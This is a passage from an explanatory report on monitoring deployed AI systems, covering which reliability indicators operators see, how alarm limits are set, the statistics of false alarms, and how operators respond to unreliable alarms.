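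The out-of-range share reads normal when the inputs are wrong but plausible. A sensor frozen at 71 degrees stays in range all day, as the false valve reading at Milford Haven presumably did. Range checks on single values also pass impossible combinations, such as a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms. In the scanner example, every scan came from a familiar machine, so the out-of-range share would have stayed at zero while the drift statistic rose. When one input in 100 is absurd, the out-of-range share rises but the drift statistic barely changes, so it makes sense to compute both. It also helps to read confidence alongside them, because a model's estimate of its own accuracy tends to become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

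### Recent accuracy

Recent accuracy is the share of recently labelled outputs that were right, where a labelled output is one whose correct answer somebody has established. It seems the most direct of the six indicators, but with few labels it is very uncertain. If a model was right on 45 of its last 50 labelled cases, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 50) = 0.083, or about 8 percentage points either way

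If an AI gets 45 of 50 labelled cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. The Wilson interval, a better formula when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, gives a lopsided range, here 79% to 96%. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the margin, so it takes 200 labelled cases to get within about 4 points and more than 850 to get within 2.

These margins determine which changes an operator can detect. The drop from 94% to 91% accuracy over a week in our earlier example could easily be chance unless each week's figure rests on at least about 590 labelled cases. A large drop takes far fewer cases to detect. If true accuracy were still 94%, a sample of 20 labelled outputs would have 12 or fewer correct only about once in 90,000 samples.

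Labels may arrive late. A radiologist may read a scan within the hour, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Averaging over past cases adds more delay. Suppose a display shows accuracy over the last 50 labelled cases, and the model's true accuracy drops suddenly from 90% to 60%. After ten new labels, the display will show about 84%, which is within the margin of error around 90%.

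An overall figure can also hide a serious weakness. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* compared a commercial program for detecting brain haemorrhage with specialists' reports on 4,203 scans, of which 9.2% showed bleeding. The program found 85% of the haemorrhages and correctly cleared 98% of the other scans, so its overall accuracy was about 97%. A program that never reported a haemorrhage would have been right on almost 91% of the same scans. Detection also varied by location, with the program finding 94% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 44% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. For rare but serious conditions, a display should show the share of real cases found, and engineers should check that share for each important subgroup.

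Accuracy can also mislead when staff label only the outputs that look suspicious. The labelled cases will then contain too many errors overall but none of the confident mistakes that nobody questioned. Labelling a small random sample of all outputs avoids this.

### Human overrides

The override rate is the share of human-reviewed outputs that people changed or rejected, and the software can compute it as soon as they act. If staff review 50 of 1,000 outputs and change ten, the rate is 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 outputs would give a misleading rate of 1%.

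The override rate measures how people and the AI system behave together. In the earlier example, two hospital operators reviewed the same 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong. Operator A flagged 44 (22%) and Operator B flagged 84 (42%). If we treat a flag as an override, the rate nearly doubles when B takes over from A, even though the model hasn't changed. Now suppose the model gets worse just as A comes back on shift, and 80 of the 200 outputs are wrong. If A flags the same share of wrong outputs and the same share of correct outputs as before, A will flag 68 (34%). The override rate will have fallen from 42% to 34% even though the model's errors have doubled.

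A very low override rate may mean that the AI system is excellent or that people are accepting its outputs without checking them, which is the misuse that Lee and See describe. To find out which, a reviewer has to recheck a sample of both the accepted and the overridden outputs.

### Disagreement among models

Correct answers are slow to arrive and a model's confidence can be wrong, so some engineers run several models on the same input and measure how many agree. This check doesn't require the correct answer or access to the monitored system's inner workings. That matters in radiology, which accounts for about 76% of the AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. Hospitals run many of these devices with little monitoring, and suppliers generally sell them as closed products.

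Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a check, which they call an ensembled monitoring model. They trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 labelled brain scans from a public collection. Each network decides whether a scan shows a haemorrhage, and the monitor reports how many of the five agree with the commercial program. The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans from their own hospital:

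| | Commercial program right | Commercial program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five agreed, the program was wrong on 8.5% of scans, and when at least one disagreed, it was wrong on 35%. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but a radiologist who reviewed every scan with disagreement would recheck 45% of all scans, and the program would have been right on about two-thirds of those.

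The 138 scans on which all five networks agreed with the program's wrong answer, 23% of its 592 errors, are the more serious problem. If each network erred on 20% of scans, independently of the others and of the program, we would expect fewer than one such case. But the networks and the program did poorly on the same scans, those with very faint bleeds or with calcium deposits and tumours that look like blood. Adding more models of the same kind won't remove a weakness they all share, and unanimous agreement may make the operator more confident in a wrong result.

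The benefit also depended on how common haemorrhages were. The researchers reweighted their data to represent wards where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show bleeding, and assumed that radiologists always correct an error when they recheck a scan. At 5%, when the program reported a haemorrhage, rechecking the low-agreement cases improved accuracy by 38% relative to the program alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. When the program reported no haemorrhage, accuracy improved by only 0.41%, because the program was already right on 98% of those results, and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. A hospital would need a different threshold for each type of result, and probably for each ward.

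Agreement is available as soon as all the models have run. Fang and colleagues suggest also tracking it over weeks, because a change in the usual pattern could signal new patients, scanners or procedures, but they did not test this use. The method also requires someone to collect thousands of labelled cases for every task before monitoring starts, and adding more data kept helping until about 10,000 scans.

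Engineers with access to a model's internals can look for signs of failure there. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained predictors on the internal activity of language-model agents working on command-line, database and programming tasks. These predictors estimated success better than methods based on the agents' visible output. The study used fairly small open models, and a customer of a closed commercial system couldn't apply the method.

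### Deciding what the operator sees

An indicator belongs on the operator's screen only if some value of it would change what the operator does. The designer can test this by trying to complete a sentence such as "if this figure reaches 20%, the operator will ...". If nobody can finish the sentence, the indicator should be shown to the engineers who maintain the AI system instead.

For the invented example, the answers might be:

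| Indicator | What the operator could do about it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Send a doubtful output to a human reviewer | Operator |
| Calibration error | Nothing during the shift | Engineers |
| Input drift | Nothing until someone finds the cause | Engineers |
| Share of inputs outside the expected range | Check the data feed and hold the results | Operator |
| Recent accuracy | Stop the system, if labels arrive within the shift | Operator, or engineers if labels are slow |
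| Override rate | Nothing until someone learns who was right | Engineers and the shift supervisor |

This leaves three indicators for each system, or 60 on the operator's screen. The software still checks all 120. The engineers' indicators can be far more detailed, because engineers have time to explore them. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Chatzimparmpas (2025) describes interactive dashboards that let specialists compare models, adjust their settings and find cases that are hard to classify. Such tools suit someone who can spend several hours on one model. Even for specialists the evidence is incomplete, since 196 of the 542 visualisation techniques in his survey had no evaluation.

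One objection to the rule is that some indicators matter only in combination. Drift alone may require no action, but drift with falling confidence may be a good reason to hold a system's results. In that case, the designer can have the software detect the combination and show the operator a single notice instead of permanently displaying both figures.

Another objection is that an indicator may build appropriate trust over months without prompting any particular action. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses the word "assurance" for any property or behaviour of an AI system that raises or lowers a user's trust. By that definition, almost anything on the screen could qualify, including a reassuring green light that never changes. The selection rule is stricter, because making the operator feel better is not enough. A track record passes only if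 it leads the operator to check one system more often than another.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient set

Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, turned the selection of displayed quantities into a mathematical problem. They start with a machine whose behaviour follows known linear equations and list every quantity that a screen could show. For any set S of these quantities, they calculate a "user information index", written Γ(S). This counts how many independent aspects of the machine's condition a person could work out from the displayed values and their rates of change. They then look for the set that does the following:

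minimise the number of quantities in S

subject to Γ(S) = Γ(S together with the task quantities)

and Γ(S) ≥ k

The first condition represents situation awareness, meaning that the operator understands the present state and can predict what comes next. It holds when adding the quantities that define the task would give the operator no new information. The second condition represents trust. The number k is high when the operator has little trust in the automation, so a distrustful operator gets more information.

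The paper's small example is a robot that moves along a line, carries a camera and has to stay above a minimum speed. The screen can show position, speed, acceleration or the camera's direction. Showing speed is enough for the task, and so is showing position, because the operator can see how fast it changes. Acceleration alone is not enough, because the operator would also need the starting speed to work out the current speed. Position has an index of 3, speed 2, and acceleration and camera direction 1 each. With high trust (k of 1 or 2), the screen must show only speed or position. At k = 3 it must show position, and at k = 4, the lowest trust, it must show both position and camera direction.

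The researchers then applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators, where the operator had to maintain the flow of power to one substation. In normal operation, an operator with high trust needed readings from the 17 generators directly connected to that substation in the simplified network. An operator with moderate trust needed five more, and one with no trust needed all 54. With half of the generators out of service, the high-trust operator needed only 15 readings, because the operator could in principle infer the other two.

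Trying every combination would take too long for a large system. The method therefore discards sets that cannot work and, where trust is lower, builds a screen step by step by adding the quantities that provide the most information. The resulting set may be larger than the best possible one, but the researchers can calculate a limit on how much larger.

Several assumptions limit how well this method applies to displays for AI systems. It assumes the operator can infer every rate of change and combination from the screen, which is optimistic for 17 generators. It also assumes that low trust calls for more information, which the researchers did not test with operators. Most importantly, it assumes that the automation correctly follows the operator's commands, whereas reliability indicators exist because an AI system may not work correctly. There are also no known equations connecting an AI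 system's drift, confidence and accuracy.

Designers can leave out what the operator can infer from the rest of the screen. If a screen shows that a system's average confidence is 90% and its recent accuracy is 80% on the same outputs, the operator can see that it is overconfident by about ten percentage points. A separate calibration figure would add little for the operator, though engineers would still need it to find which outputs cause the gap.

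## Deciding which indicators may raise an alarm, and at what limit

In the invented example, the operator can see three indicators for each AI system, and engineers watch the others. Somebody has to decide which indicators may interrupt the operator. In the process industries, a team decides this for each alarm in a review called alarm rationalisation. According to ISA, the team compares each proposed alarm with the criteria in the site's alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm at that site. If the alarm meets the criteria, the team records its limit, its cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the action the operator should take. The team then gives the alarm a priority.

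The 120 indicators in the example fall into only six types, so the team can settle each type once and then look for systems that need different treatment. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a facilitator and experts from several disciplines. For a hospital's models, these might be an operator, the engineer who maintains the models, someone who runs the data feeds, and a doctor who knows how a wrong result affects a patient. At an existing plant, the Centre accepts a shorter review that fixes only the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. It considers the full review essential for a new design, and most AI displays are new designs.

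### Cause, consequence, response and time

Suppose one of the 20 systems reads brain scans and releases its results before a radiologist sees them. The team is considering an alarm on the share of the system's inputs that fall outside the expected range. A likely cause of a rise in that share is a scanner that has started sending images in the wrong format. If nobody acts, the system will release results based on those images. The operator would hold the results and call whoever looks after the data feed.

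Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a vendor's guide, also includes a step in which the team records how the operator can confirm that the alarm is true. This matters because stopping a healthy system also does harm. Here, the operator could open three recent scans.

The time available to respond runs from the alarm to the last moment the operator can prevent the harm. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* recommends comparing this time with the longest time an operator takes to respond. If the operator needs 20 minutes and has only 15, the team has to move the limit closer to normal operation so that the alarm comes earlier. But a limit set too close will raise alarms for harmless variation.

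Sometimes no limit gives the operator enough time to respond without causing constant false alarms. The software should then hold the results automatically instead of relying on an alarm. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, similarly concludes from Three Mile Island that a plant's safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

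### Alarms, alerts, events and prompts

An indicator that fails this review can still be useful. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. Under EEMUA's definition, an alert can wait until the operator has time. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, a post by the safety consultancy exida, gives ISA's definition of a prompt: a request for a timely response as part of normal operation. The post also describes events that software records in a database for later analysis and never shows to the operator.

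In the AI example, a request for the operator to approve a scheduled model update is a prompt. If the software automatically sends a doubtful output to a human reviewer, that is an event.

exida puts part of the blame for overloaded alarm systems on the habit of using the alarm list to tell operators everything. A message meant for a maintenance technician or a process engineer is not an alarm for the operator, however important it is. ISA published its alarm standard in 2009 but did not issue separate guidance on these other messages, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications*, until 2023.

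Names also differ between industries and products. OPC Foundation's *Annex C Mapping to EEMUA (Informative)* matches EEMUA's terms to those of a standard for exchanging data between control systems. It lists no direct equivalent for an alert and notes that some industries call alerts prompts or warnings. Anyone who connects AI software to an existing alarm system should check that the software's alerts don't arrive as low-priority alarms.

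### Setting the priority

Operators use an alarm's priority to decide which alarm to answer first. Teams usually base the priority on how severe the consequence is and how soon it will happen. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* describes a matrix that starts from the most severe consequence and adjusts for urgency. A site can also set a fixed rule, such as giving the highest priority to every alarm that signals immediate danger to life. E2G suggests trying the matrix on a few representative alarms before applying it to the rest.

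The same indicator can need different alarm priorities on different systems. An out-of-range alarm should have high priority on the scan reader, because its results go out unchecked. Low priority may be enough on a system that only sorts a radiologist's reading list, because the radiologist will look at every scan anyway.

Industry guides set a target of about 5% high-priority alarms, 15% medium and 80% low across a whole site, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. At the target rate of 72 alarms a shift, three or four would be high-priority, about 11 medium and about 57 low. The percentages are calculated from alarms that actually sound, so one faulty high-priority alarm that keeps repeating can distort them.

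In *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, an engineering dissertation on two companies, Guy (2016) found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit. At that rate, more than a quarter of all alarms would be high-priority, and an operator facing several at once would learn little from the label. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that changing priorities one alarm at a time can make such a system worse, and advises a fuller review.

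### What becomes of the six indicators

Applied to the invented example, the review might produce this table. The times are invented too.

| Indicator | Likely cause of a change | Consequence of inaction | Operator's response | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Unusual cases, or a poor sensor | Some doubtful results go out | Send them to a human reviewer | An hour or more | Alert |
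| Calibration error | Model update, or different cases | People misread the stated confidence | None during the shift | Days | Engineers' report |
| Input drift | New scanner, or different patients | Possibly none | None until someone finds the cause | Days | Engineers' report |
| Share of inputs outside the expected range | Wrong format, wrong units or misdirected cases | Results rest on bad data | Hold the results and check the feed | Minutes | Alarm |
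| Recent accuracy | Fault in the model, or different cases | Many wrong results go out | Stop the system or send its cases to reviewers | Under an hour | Alarm for a large fall, alert for a small one |
| Override rate | Worse model, or more cautious staff | Unknown until someone rechecks a sample | None during the shift | Days | Report to engineers and the shift supervisor |

Only two of the six types can raise an alarm, which leaves 40 possible alarms instead of 120. The number is smaller still if some systems get their labels too late for an accuracy alarm to be useful.

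Drift may be the earliest sign of a fault, and without an alarm, engineers will learn of it from a daily report, hours later than an operator would have. This delay is acceptable only because the operator could not have done anything useful with the warning. If a site gives its operators a response to drift, such as switching to a backup model, the team should review the decision not to raise an alarm for it.

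### What a 1% false-alarm chance does to a shift

Suppose the team had skipped the review and let all 120 indicators raise alarms. Each check has a 1% chance of breaching its limit when nothing is wrong, and we assume for now that the checks are independent. Then:

120 × 0.01 = 1.2 false alarms expected every ten minutes

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.70, the chance of at least one in any ten minutes

8,640 × 0.01 = 86 false alarms a shift

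Now add two real faults a shift, each with a 90% chance of raising an alarm. That makes 1.8 true alarms on average, so the share of alarms that are true is:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 86.4) = 0.02, or 2%

The total is about 88 alarms a shift, or 1.2 every ten minutes. This is slightly above the industry's target of one but well below two, the rate above which the guides rate a system as poor. Of every 50 alarms, 49 are false, but a manager who looked only at the alarm rate would still think the system acceptable. If each alarm takes the operator three minutes, as we assumed earlier for an AI alarm, false alarms alone will take up more than four hours of the shift. People also respond less to alarms that are usually false.

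The team has to reduce false alarms to make a larger share of alarms true. Catching every fault would raise that share only from 2.0% to 2.3%, because there are thousands of opportunities for a false alarm and only two for a true one.

One way is to raise an alarm only after two successive breaches. If the checks are independent:

8,640 × 0.01² = 0.9 false alarms a shift

0.90² = 0.81, the chance of catching a fault in its first two checks

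1.62 ÷ (1.62 + 0.86) = 0.65, the share of alarms that are true

The alarm now comes ten minutes later, and it is more likely to miss a fault that lasts for only two checks. If the fault lasts longer, the same arithmetic gives an 89% chance of two successive breaches within three checks and 97% within four.

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes this rule of waiting for successive breaches, for software that predicts bad outcomes in business processes. It recommends choosing the limit and the number of successive breaches together, and our example shows why. Suppose an indicator's healthy and faulty values follow two bell curves, as in signal detection theory. The team can then loosen the limit until each check has a 2.4% chance of a false breach. Requiring two successive breaches will again catch 90% of faults, but with about five false alarms a shift instead of 0.9.

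### When checks are not independent

Successive checks of the same indicator often use much of the same data. If recent accuracy covers the last 50 labelled cases and ten new labels arrive between checks, each check shares 40 cases with the one before. An unlucky run of errors will stay in the figure for several checks, so waiting for a second breach before raising an alarm will do little to filter it out.

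Suppose that after one false breach, the next check has a 60% chance of another. The shift will still have about 86 false breaches, but in about 35 runs. A second breach occurs in 60% of these runs, so the two-breach rule produces about 21 false alarms a shift rather than 0.9. Real faults also tend to stay visible from one check to the next, which raises detection from 81% towards 90%. Even at 90%, only about 8% of alarms would be true.

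Engineers can find out how much successive checks depend on each other by counting how often one breach followed another during a few weeks when the system was healthy. They can also make the checks more independent by waiting for a fresh batch of labels before each one. If ten labels arrive every ten minutes, checks of the last 50 cases would be 50 minutes apart, which may be too slow for an alarm.

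Indicators of one system are correlated for a different reason. A single fault, such as a broken scanner, can reduce confidence, raise drift and push inputs out of range all at once. In the extreme case, a system's six indicators always breach together. The average is still 1.2 false alarms every ten minutes, but the chance of any alarm in a ten-minute period drops from 70% to 18% because the alarms arrive six at a time. If two systems breach in the same ten minutes, the operator gets 12 alarms, which is enough to count as an alarm flood. In the extreme case this would happen by chance about once a shift, whereas with independent indicators it would practically never happen.

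Correlation also makes it less useful to require two indicators to breach their limits before an alarm sounds. If both depend on the same data feed, one corrupted feed can push both past their limits and cause a false alarm. Grouping a system's breaches into a single alarm is safer, since the operator will investigate them together anyway.

### Fitting the limit to the time and the cost

The arithmetic so far treats the false-alarm chance as something the team can choose freely. In practice the time available restricts it. Suppose a fault makes the share of out-of-range inputs rise by one percentage point a minute, and the results become unsafe at 40%. The operator needs 12 minutes to respond, and software that checks every ten minutes can notice a breach up to ten minutes late. The highest safe limit is therefore:

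40 − 12 − 10 = 18%

Waiting for a second breach lowers the limit by another ten points, to 8%. If the share normally varies between 2% and 10%, an 8% limit will raise alarms on healthy days. If the team checked this indicator every minute instead, two breaches would take at most two minutes, and the limit could be 26%. But checks a minute apart share even more data, so requiring a second breach will filter out fewer false alarms.

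The choice of limit should also weigh the benefit of catching failures against the disruption from false alarms. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that interrupt AI-controlled robots when they seem to be failing. In one set of tasks, a monitor caught 88% of failures. Given how common failures were and how long the tasks took, it would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate was below 1.01%. The researchers had set it for a rate of 5%, and on new data the rate was 7.25%. With another robot model, the rate needed to be below 0.45% and was 7.04%.

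A conventional setting such as 1% or 5% is therefore only a starting point. The team needs to estimate the harm a false alarm causes, such as a delayed diagnosis or a stopped production line, and compare it with the harm a true alarm prevents. It also needs to measure the false-alarm rate on data it did not use to choose the limit.

### Deadbands and time delays

Once the review has set an alarm's limit and priority, engineers choose settings that stop it from repeating needlessly. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) covers two of these settings, deadbands and delay times.

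A deadband, also called hysteresis, sets a separate point at which the alarm clears. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents operating a chemical process, gives the rule for a high alarm with limit L and deadband h:

alarm starts when value ≥ L

alarm clears when value < L − h

Suppose the limit for out-of-range inputs is 20% and successive checks give 21%, 19%, 22%, 18%, 20% and 14%. Without a deadband, the operator gets three alarms. With a deadband of five points, the alarm starts at 21% and stays on until the value drops to 14%, so the operator gets only one.

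A deadband does not delay the first alarm, but it can prevent a later one. If staff repair the feed but the share settles at 16%, the alarm stays on, and the operator gets no new signal when a second fault pushes the share to 30%. A deadband also does not prevent a false alarm that occurs only once.

A time delay makes the software wait before it raises an alarm, so that brief breaches of a limit don't trigger one. Hospitals have tried this with bedside monitors, and *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews the results. In intensive care, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In trauma care, researchers recorded 316,688 alarms from 6,701 patients over 12 months and calculated that a two-second delay would remove 25% of the alarms and a five-second delay 49%.

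The review compares delaying an alarm with lowering the alarm limit for blood oxygen, which may allow more episodes of dangerously low oxygen. But these percentages measure only how many alarms the delays removed, not whether any patient needed help sooner. The gains also depend on continuous monitoring. Software that checks every ten minutes cannot distinguish a five-second breach from a nine-minute one, and its shortest possible delay is ten minutes.

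### Limits that vary with the operating state

A fixed alarm limit can suit one kind of work but not another. In 2018 the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma blew out and the rig caught fire. IOGP reports that the rig's alarm system was poorly designed for the different phases of the work, such as drilling and pulling the pipe out of the well. The system would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, but both the day driller and the night driller had switched it off entirely.

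ISA's *Applying alarm management* discusses alarm settings that change with the state of the plant and limits that software calculates as conditions change. For an AI system, the states might be day and night. Suppose the scan reader's average confidence is 90% by day but 84% at night, when patients are sicker. A single limit of 85% would raise an alarm every night, while a single limit of 80% would miss a fall to 82% during the day. Setting the limit at 85% by day and 79% at night avoids both problems.

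This works only if the software identifies the current state correctly. If it applies the night limit at noon, it will miss the daytime fault. Each state also needs its own record of healthy operation, and rare states may never have enough data for a good limit.

Limits that follow recent data can miss a slow decline. Suppose the software sets the limit each week at five points below the previous week's average accuracy. A system that loses one point a week will never reach the limit, even though it will lose 12 points in 12 weeks. Engineers can guard against this by also setting a fixed minimum.

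### Control charts and many tests at once

Engineers can also base limits on how much an indicator normally varies. The statistician Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s. It puts limits three standard deviations above and below the indicator's average. For recent accuracy, the limits narrow as the number of labelled cases grows, like the margin of error we calculated earlier. If accuracy is usually 94%, the lower limit is about 84% with 50 cases and 89% with 200. A fixed limit of 89% would therefore raise far too many false alarms with only 50 cases.

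When nothing is wrong and values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of checks fall outside the limits, or about 23 false alarms in a shift of 8,640 checks. The chart detects large changes quickly but is slow to detect small ones. It takes an average of 44 checks to detect a change of one standard deviation in an indicator, which is more than seven hours at one check every ten minutes.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations so that they don't go unnoticed. To detect a rise, the software updates a running sum S at each check:

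new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + (value − usual average) ÷ standard deviation − 0.5)

This chart raises an alarm when S exceeds 5, and it keeps a similar sum for falls. It detects a change of one standard deviation after about ten checks and raises about 19 false alarms per work shift across the 120 indicators. For a change of three standard deviations, it is slightly slower than Shewhart's chart, taking 2.6 checks on average instead of 2. Both sets of figures assume independent checks, so the overlapping data we saw earlier would produce more false alarms with this chart too.

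Correction for multiple tests starts from the number of checks. The best-known method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by that number. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% in each round of 120 checks, each check may have a chance of only:

0.05 ÷ 120 = 0.0004, or about 0.04%

This stricter limit reduces false alarms from 86 a shift to 3.6, but under the bell curves we assumed above, it also reduces the share of faults detected from 90% to 61%. If the team wanted only a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole shift, that share would fall to 22%. When indicators are correlated, the correction still keeps false alarms below the chosen level, but it is stricter than necessary and so misses more faults than it needs to.

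Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms it raises, and it allows looser limits when many indicators show strong signs of a fault at the same time. With two faults in 72 rounds of checks, most rounds have no fault, so the method would behave much like Bonferroni here.

The table compares the main rules for all 120 indicators and two faults a shift.

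| Rule | False alarms a shift | Faults caught at the first opportunity | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach, 1% chance per check | 86 | 90% | 2% |
| One breach, Bonferroni limit | 3.6 | 61% | 25% |
| Two breaches, 2.4% chance per check | 5 | 90% | 26% |
| Two breaches, 1% chance per check | 0.9 | 81% | 65% |
| Two breaches, 1% chance, correlated checks | 21 | 81% to 90% | 7% to 8% |

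Waiting for a second breach works better than tightening the limit if the checks are independent and the operator can wait ten minutes. The alarm review helps under every rule. Allowing only the 40 justified indicators to raise alarms cuts false alarms by two-thirds, without reducing detection as long as the faults show up in those indicators.

### Needless drift alerts in practice

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers about running models in production. The problem that came up most often was false alerts, which went off when the model was performing adequately. Some teams silenced them, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. On-call shifts lasted one or two weeks, and one engineer said that colleagues, especially new ones, dreaded them because of the false alerts. That engineer's company was building a tool to reduce false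 alerts, based on which alerts people had acted on before.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries and reported that setting alert limits was difficult and that monitoring caused alert fatigue. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the findings may apply less to companies with large monitoring departments. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, found that repeated alerts with no clear action lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitoring.

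A drift alert doesn't show what staff should do. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, financial technology and online retail. They point out that neither the size of a change in the data nor its source shows whether anyone needs to intervene. A sales campaign can cause a large, harmless shift, while a small one may come from a corrupted data feed. To find the cause, staff often have to match error reports from several systems and call other teams. Some teams had limits based on knowledge of the business, such as 4% to 6% of cases being positive. A breach of such a limit is easier to interpret than a rise in an abstract drift score.

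Some needless alerts come from the statistics alone. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data in which nothing had changed. With the population stability index and the common limit of 0.2, the number of days with a false alarm depended heavily on how many cases arrived each day:

| Cases a day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
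| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

These are averages over five runs. The small-sample effect described earlier explains much of the pattern. With 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so a limit of 0.2 leaves almost no margin. A team that copies this limit from a bank with thousands of cases a day will get frequent alerts on a small system.

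Singh also tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 and detected up to 90% of strong drift. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised equally few false alarms but detected almost no drift, so a low false-alarm count alone is a poor reason to choose a detector.

Singh's results on multiple tests are less convincing. Singh claims that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables show identical counts with and without it. Singh also divides 0.05 by 14 inputs and gets 0.007 instead of 0.0036. The study is one small simulation by a single author, and its most useful results are those for the stability index.

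Research on live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only an offline or controlled test, and nine had an evaluation in live production. A team therefore can't count on a tool's default limits to suit its own systems.

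A team can test proposed alarm limits on its own records before any operator hears an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the past month or year of alarms and working out how they would have looked with the proposed changes. For AI systems, engineers can apply the new limits to the stored indicator values, count the alarms in periods when nothing was wrong, and measure how long each known fault would have gone unnoticed.

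## How operators respond to false alarms and to one unreliable indicator among many

Stored records can show how many false alarms a set of limits would have raised, but not how operators will behave after a month of them. Most evidence on how operators respond comes from laboratory experiments in which people work with an aid that researchers have made unreliable in a known way.

### Compliance and reliance

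In 2001 Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is not checking for faults when it is silent. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly. A nurse who ignores a beeping monitor but never checks on patients whose monitors are quiet shows low compliance and high reliance.

Compliance makes sense if most alarms are true, and reliance makes sense if the alarms miss few faults. In the invented example, when all 120 indicators could raise alarms, only 2% of alarms were true, but the alarms caught 90% of faults. The operator would have good reason to doubt any particular alarm and little reason to look for faults between alarms. Meyer's distinction therefore implies that false alarms will reduce compliance and misses will reduce reliance.

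In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this by recording where people looked. Four groups flew a simulated drone. One group had no automatic monitor of the aircraft's condition, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. Someone who relies on the monitor doesn't need to keep looking at the gauges, so eye movements are a fairly direct measure of reliance. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

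But false alarms may do wider damage than misses. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. One possible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a miss.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 participants monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms, as Meyer's distinction predicts. This suggests that the wider damage in earlier work came partly from how noticeable false alarms are. The study doesn't rule out that false alarms do some damage to reliance,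 because it compared two faulty aids. In a control room, false alarms are much more noticeable than misses, so the 2007 result may be closer to what happens there.

Operators may also comply without trusting the alarm. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), a study of 88 people doing a simulated flight task, proposes that trust affects dependence only when people have an obvious choice and there is some risk. If a site's rules require operators to answer every alarm, they may promptly press the acknowledge button and do nothing more, while believing almost none of the alarms. Quick responses are then poor evidence of trust.

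### Responding about as often as alarms are true

When people can't tell true alarms from false ones, the share they respond to tends to be about the same as the share that are true. If half are true, people respond to about half. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this pattern as probability matching.

Spain and Bliss found something similar in a 2009 experiment, reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. They showed 41 students radar images for one second each, then an aid's estimate of the chance that the image contained a target. The estimates were 25%, 50% or 75%, and they matched the true rates. With clear images, the students reported a target on 34%, 52% and 77% of trials respectively.

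The students' errors are evidence that the aid's estimate influenced them. When there was no target, they reported one 26% of the time if the aid gave a 25% chance of a target, and 63% of the time if it gave a 75% chance. Their closeness to the true rates is weaker evidence, because students who saw the targets well would also have come close.

Matching wastes information. If 75% of alarms are true and the operator can't tell which, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them is right less often:

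0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, or about 63%

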